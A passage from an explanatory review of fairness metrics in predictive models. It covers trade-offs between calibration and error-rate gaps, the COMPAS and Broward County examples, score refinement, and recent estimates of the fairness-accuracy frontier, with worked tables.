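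Elzayn and Goldin tested whether real corrections behave like this on the four datasets from their feature ablation, using methods from two software libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The Fairlearn methods retrain a model under a limit on a chosen gap, such as the gap in selection rates or false positive rates. The AI Fairness 360 methods reweight the training data, alter a finished model's predictions, or give members of the disadvantaged group the favourable decision in uncertain cases. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other. They also tended to make predictions worse, which raised the net total.

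In a second test, Elzayn and Goldin trained logistic regressions to maximise

$$\text{log-likelihood}-\lambda\,\delta_B$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises the balance gaps. Raising λ reduced δ_B but increased δ_C, and the total rose because accuracy got worse. Penalising only the gap in the positive class also improved the gap in the negative class on some datasets. On COMPAS, however, reducing the gap among reoffenders increased the gap among non-reoffenders so much that its sign flipped.

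Part of this outcome was inevitable, because when scores are calibrated and prediction doesn't improve, any fall in δ_B must come with a rise in δ_C at least as large. The more useful finding is that popular correction methods tend to reduce accuracy, though Elzayn and Goldin show by how much only in charts.

A correction can still be worthwhile, but without better prediction it can lower the absolute total by at most the amount by which that total exceeds the net total. For the court whose questionnaire worked only for group 0, the absolute total was 0.065 and the net total was 0.037, so the limit was about 0.028, more than 40% of the absolute total. In ProPublica's COMPAS counts the two totals are equal, so no correction with the same MSE could have lowered the absolute total.

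Sometimes only one gap matters much. Bell and colleagues describe a school that predicts which students will fail ninth grade and offers them tutoring. A false negative leaves a struggling student without help, while a false positive gives a student some unnecessary tutoring. The school could reasonably equalise false negative rates and accept a larger gap in predictive value, even if the net total rises.

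### Closing a gap with worse predictions

A gap can also close because a model has become less informative. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with a model they trained on the Broward County data to predict arrests for violent crime. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, where 0.5 is no better than chance. But if the court detains everyone with a risk above 25%, Black defendants have a much higher false positive rate than white defendants.

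Corbett-Davies and Goel then put low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together in larger and larger pools and gave everyone in a pool its average risk, which amounts to ignoring facts that could distinguish them. Fewer Black defendants now had scores above 25%, so their false positive rate fell. By the time it matched the rate for white defendants, the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57. The Black defendants whom the court would still detain were no longer the riskiest ones, but those who happened to be in a pool with an average risk above 25%.

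The effect of pooling on the false positive rate depends on the threshold. Complete pooling would give every Black defendant a score of 21%, so the court would detain none of them with a threshold of 25%. With a threshold of 20%, it would detain them all, and their false positive rate would rise to 100%.

If the scores are calibrated within groups, pooling raises the average score of Black non-reoffenders towards 21%. This widens the balance gap, which is the difference between their average score and that of white non-reoffenders, while the gap in false positive rates closes. The MSE and the net total also rise. Someone who measured only false positive rates would think the model had become fairer.

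Hardt and colleagues hoped that requiring equal error rates would push designers to collect better information about the group with more errors. The Broward County example is a good objection, because the model was already as informative about Black defendants as about white ones. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate mostly because their distribution of risk was different. The hope may still be justified where a model is less informative about one group, as in Pleiss and colleagues' advice to improve predictions for Black defendants.

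In this example, equalising false positive rates with the least loss means leaving the predictions alone and using two thresholds, 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print these figures the other way round, but their discussion makes sense only if white defendants face the lower threshold.) The court would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can harm both groups, since much violent crime happens within communities and the victims of the released Black defendants would mostly be Black.

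An error-rate gap can shrink without anyone being better off. Suppose the court detains 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 25%. The police then arrest 100 more low-risk Black people for minor drug offences, and the court releases them all. The rate drops to 20%, although the court still detains the same 100 people. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a case like this to argue that false positive rates are a poor measure of a group's welfare.

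### How accuracy makes room for near-equality

Few people would insist that two rates be exactly equal, so it matters how small a classifier can make the gap. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the gaps can be very small only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, meaning that the people in each group's positive class have an average score close to 1.

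If the base-rate gap is Δp and no calibration or balance gap is larger than ε, the inequality derived earlier from Elzayn and Goldin's equation implies that a globally calibrated score must explain at least 1 − 2ε/Δp of the variation in outcomes.

| Base-rate gap | Gaps of up to 2 points | Gaps of up to 5 points | Gaps of up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 points | 80% | 50% | 0% |
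| 30 points | 87% | 67% | 33% |

In ProPublica's counts, the base-rate gap is 12 points, so keeping every gap within 5 points would require a score that explains at least 17% of the variation, whereas COMPAS explains 9%.

To study the same question, Bell and colleagues used a program to list combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV for two groups, all in whole percentages. A combination was feasible if it satisfied Chouldechova's equation in both groups and no metric differed between them by more than a set tolerance. Over all pairs of base rates, the number of feasible combinations grew from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were 7,554 feasible combinations when the PPV was below 25% and 10,007 when it was 75% or more.

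So a higher PPV goes with modestly more room, about a third. The exact counts mean little, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, because the equation has to hold exactly in whole percentages and a combination counts only if the numbers happen to divide evenly. PPV also measures only one side of accuracy, since a classifier that flags a few obvious cases can have a PPV of 99% and miss nearly all the others.

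Their result for percent correct is cleaner. If both groups have the same error rates, their percent correct differs by the base-rate gap times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. With a base-rate gap of 20 points, a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%, that comes to 4 points. Letting each error rate differ between groups by up to γ can offset a further γ. All three metrics can therefore stay within γ of each other if

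$$|FPR-FNR|\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{\Delta p}$$

A more accurate classifier meets this condition more easily, because its two error rates can't be far apart when both are small. With a tolerance of 5 points and a base-rate gap of 20 points, any two error rates below 50% meet the condition.

Bell and colleagues then studied 32 pairings of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race, using five real datasets on Ukrainian and Portuguese students, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and American census answers. For each pairing, an optimiser searched for a set of people to flag with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs across groups. In the main test, 30% of the people in each set had to be false positives. The optimiser found such sets, of at least some sizes, for 29 of the 32 pairings.

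The size of the base-rate gap did not fully determine where the method failed. It found no solution for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. But it did find solutions for long commutes in the census data, where base rates differed by up to 21 points between racial groups. Bell and colleagues attribute the census result to the base rates being closer to 50%.

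The optimiser chose these feasible sets using everyone's true outcomes, which a trained model would have to predict. Bell and colleagues point out that some function could always select the same people, if only by memorising who they are, but a function that did so by memorising would be useless for next year's students. Their experiment shows that arithmetic rarely rules out near-equality on several metrics, but not that an ordinary model would achieve it, and they leave open how to find one that does.

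### What a more informative score makes possible

Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, proved a more direct connection between information and fairness. A new calibrated score refines an old one if, among people who had the same old score, the new scores average to that score. Refinement splits up people who had the same old score, which is the reverse of the pooling that Corbett-Davies and Goel used.

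Suppose the old score gives each of 100 loan applicants a 60% chance of repaying. The refined score gives 50 of them an 80% chance and the other 50 a 40% chance. The lender has money for 50 loans, and a positive prediction now means the applicant gets one.

| | Old score | Refined score |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repay | 30 | 40 |
| Borrowers who default | 20 | 10 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 67% |
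| False positive rate | 50% | 25% |
| PPV | 60% | 80% |

Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any fixed share of people selected, refining the score never lowers the true positive rate or PPV and never raises the false positive rate. This is because selecting the people with the highest refined scores maximises the expected number who repay.

Their main theorem applies this to fairness. Suppose the new score refines the old one within each group. Then for any threshold rule based on the old score, the lender can find one based on the new score that has the same selection rate in each group, is at least as profitable, and benefits the disadvantaged group at least as much. The theorem also holds with true positive or false positive rates in place of selection rates. The lender can use the improvement, for example, to narrow a gap while keeping its profit constant.

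A lower MSE alone does not guarantee any of this. In one of their examples, the first score gives 60% of applicants a one-third chance of repaying and 40% a three-quarters chance. The second gives 25% of applicants no chance and 75% a two-thirds chance. The second has the lower MSE, 0.167 against 0.208. But a lender that needs a 70% chance of repayment would approve 40% of applicants with the first score and nobody with the second. The second score is more accurate because it identifies applicants with no chance of repaying, whom the lender would reject anyway, but it doesn't refine the first score.

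The refinement also has to hold within each group. Garg and colleagues construct a score that refines another for the whole population but loses all information about one of the groups.

Designers can produce refinements fairly easily if they have two calibrated scores, for instance from two credit bureaus. They sort people by both scores and give everyone with the same pair of scores the average outcome for that pair. The new score refines both originals. To get the fairness guarantee, they have to do this separately for each group, and they need enough people with each pair of scores to estimate the average.

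The theorem describes what a lender could do with better information, which may differ from what it will do. Suppose everyone has a score of 50% and the lender requires 70%, so nobody gets a loan and there is no gap. Better data then make prediction perfect for group A but don't improve it for group B. With the same threshold, every reliable borrower in group A gets a loan and nobody in group B does, so the gap in true positive rates rises from 0 to 100 points. The theorem still holds, because the lender could still refuse everyone, but it has no reason to. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly to someone who already wants to limit a gap and is allowed to use different thresholds for different groups.

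Garg and colleagues also conclude that better information lowers the cost of fairness. They measure that cost against the profit from the best possible score, a benchmark that stays fixed as the lender's own score improves. Most researchers instead compare the profit with and without a fairness constraint, using the same score. The cost can then rise as the score improves. In the example, equal treatment costs nothing while the lender refuses everyone, but it becomes expensive once the lender can identify the reliable borrowers in group A.

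### Equally accurate models and the price of a correction

Models with the same MSE can have very different separate gaps. In the earlier example, the questionnaire that worked only for group 0 led to an MSE of 0.178 and balance gaps of 0.35 and −0.15. A questionnaire that reduced the MSE to the same level by improving predictions equally in both groups would have left both gaps at 0.15, and the absolute total would have been 0.037 instead of 0.065.

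Speicher and colleagues found that real models also vary in this way on the COMPAS data, so a designer should compare several equally accurate models before giving up any accuracy.

Corrections can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. Bell and colleagues report that Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) developed a method for equalising false negative rates and tested it on four public-policy problems, where it did so without lowering the PPV. They suggested that the trade-off was negligible because public programmes have limited places, so only the people at the top of the ranking count.

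Exchanging people near the cut-off lowers PPV only slightly, because their risks are similar. Suppose a programme has 500 places, and equalising false negative rates means replacing 20 people from one group with 20 from another. If the people who lose their places have a 60% risk and those who gain them have a 55% risk, the programme can expect to reach one fewer person who needs it, which lowers its PPV by 0.2 percentage points.

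Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, look for the most accurate decisions that give both groups the same PPV and the same false omission rate. They start from scores that are calibrated within groups. Applying one threshold to such scores generally produces different PPVs and false omission rates across groups. For each group, they work out every pair of the two rates that some rule could achieve, including rules that decide partly at random. Of the pairs that both groups can achieve, the most accurate is always on the edge of the set.

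In census data on income, the correction lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 81.7%. Gaps of about half a point remained because the scores were not perfectly calibrated on new data. With FICO credit scores, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%, but the correction affected the two groups more than that drop suggests.

| FICO scores | White applicants, before | Black applicants, before | Both groups, after |
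|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted applicants who would repay (PPV) | 91% | 79% | 91% |
| Share of rejected applicants who would repay (FOR) | 20% | 13% | 23% |

A group's base rate is the average of its PPV and false omission rate, weighted by the shares accepted and rejected. The share of Black applicants accepted therefore falls by about 14 percentage points or more. The corrected rule also rejects a larger proportion of people who would have repaid. Many Black applicants would probably prefer the uncorrected rule, even though the correction lowers accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

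Benger and Ligett also ask how far such decisions must depart from equal error rates. They average the difference between each group's error rates and the overall ones, and show that it equals

$$K\left(\frac{1-m}{PPV-p}-\frac{m\,(PPV-p)}{p(1-p)}\right)$$

Here m is the share of people predicted positive, p is the overall base rate, and K is proportional to the base-rate gap. If m stays the same, the expression falls as the PPV rises and reaches zero when prediction is perfect. The table shows the effect for two groups of equal size with base rates of 50% and 30%, and a classifier that flags 40% of people overall.

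| PPV, both groups | FOR, both groups | Percent correct | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20.0% | 76% | 37 points | 27 points |
| 80% | 13.3% | 84% | 21 points | 15 points |
| 90% | 6.7% | 92% | 10 points | 6 points |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

This is one of the clearest cases in which greater accuracy reduces individual gaps as well as the net total. Both shrink because the correction keeps predictive values equal at every step. Without that requirement, an improvement could help one group more than the other.

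Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve for a given gap between groups in selection rates or true positive rates. Their method needs only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule predicts a positive outcome for anyone whose probability exceeds 50%, so a person with a 70% probability adds 0.3 to the expected number of errors. To narrow the gap with the fewest added errors, the rule raises the threshold for one group and lowers it for the other. With equally large groups and a limit on the gap in selection rates, the thresholds might be 60% and 40%. Calculating the error rate and the gap for many such pairs gives the best attainable trade-off.

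Sharma and colleagues compared this curve with existing fairness methods on simulated data, labelled photographs and the Adult census data. Nearly all the methods had higher error rates than the curve at the same gap. The exception was a method that estimates a different lower limit on selection-rate gaps. Many methods also had error rates above the best one even where the fairness constraint required no change. So some of the accuracy lost when designers apply a correction is probably due to the method they use, and this may also be true of the losses in Elzayn and Goldin's experiment.

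The curve's accuracy depends on the probabilities used to compute it. For the Adult data, these came from a logistic regression, so the estimated limit would be wrong if that model's estimates of people's incomes were wrong. The limit also applies only to the information in those probabilities, so better features could still lower it.
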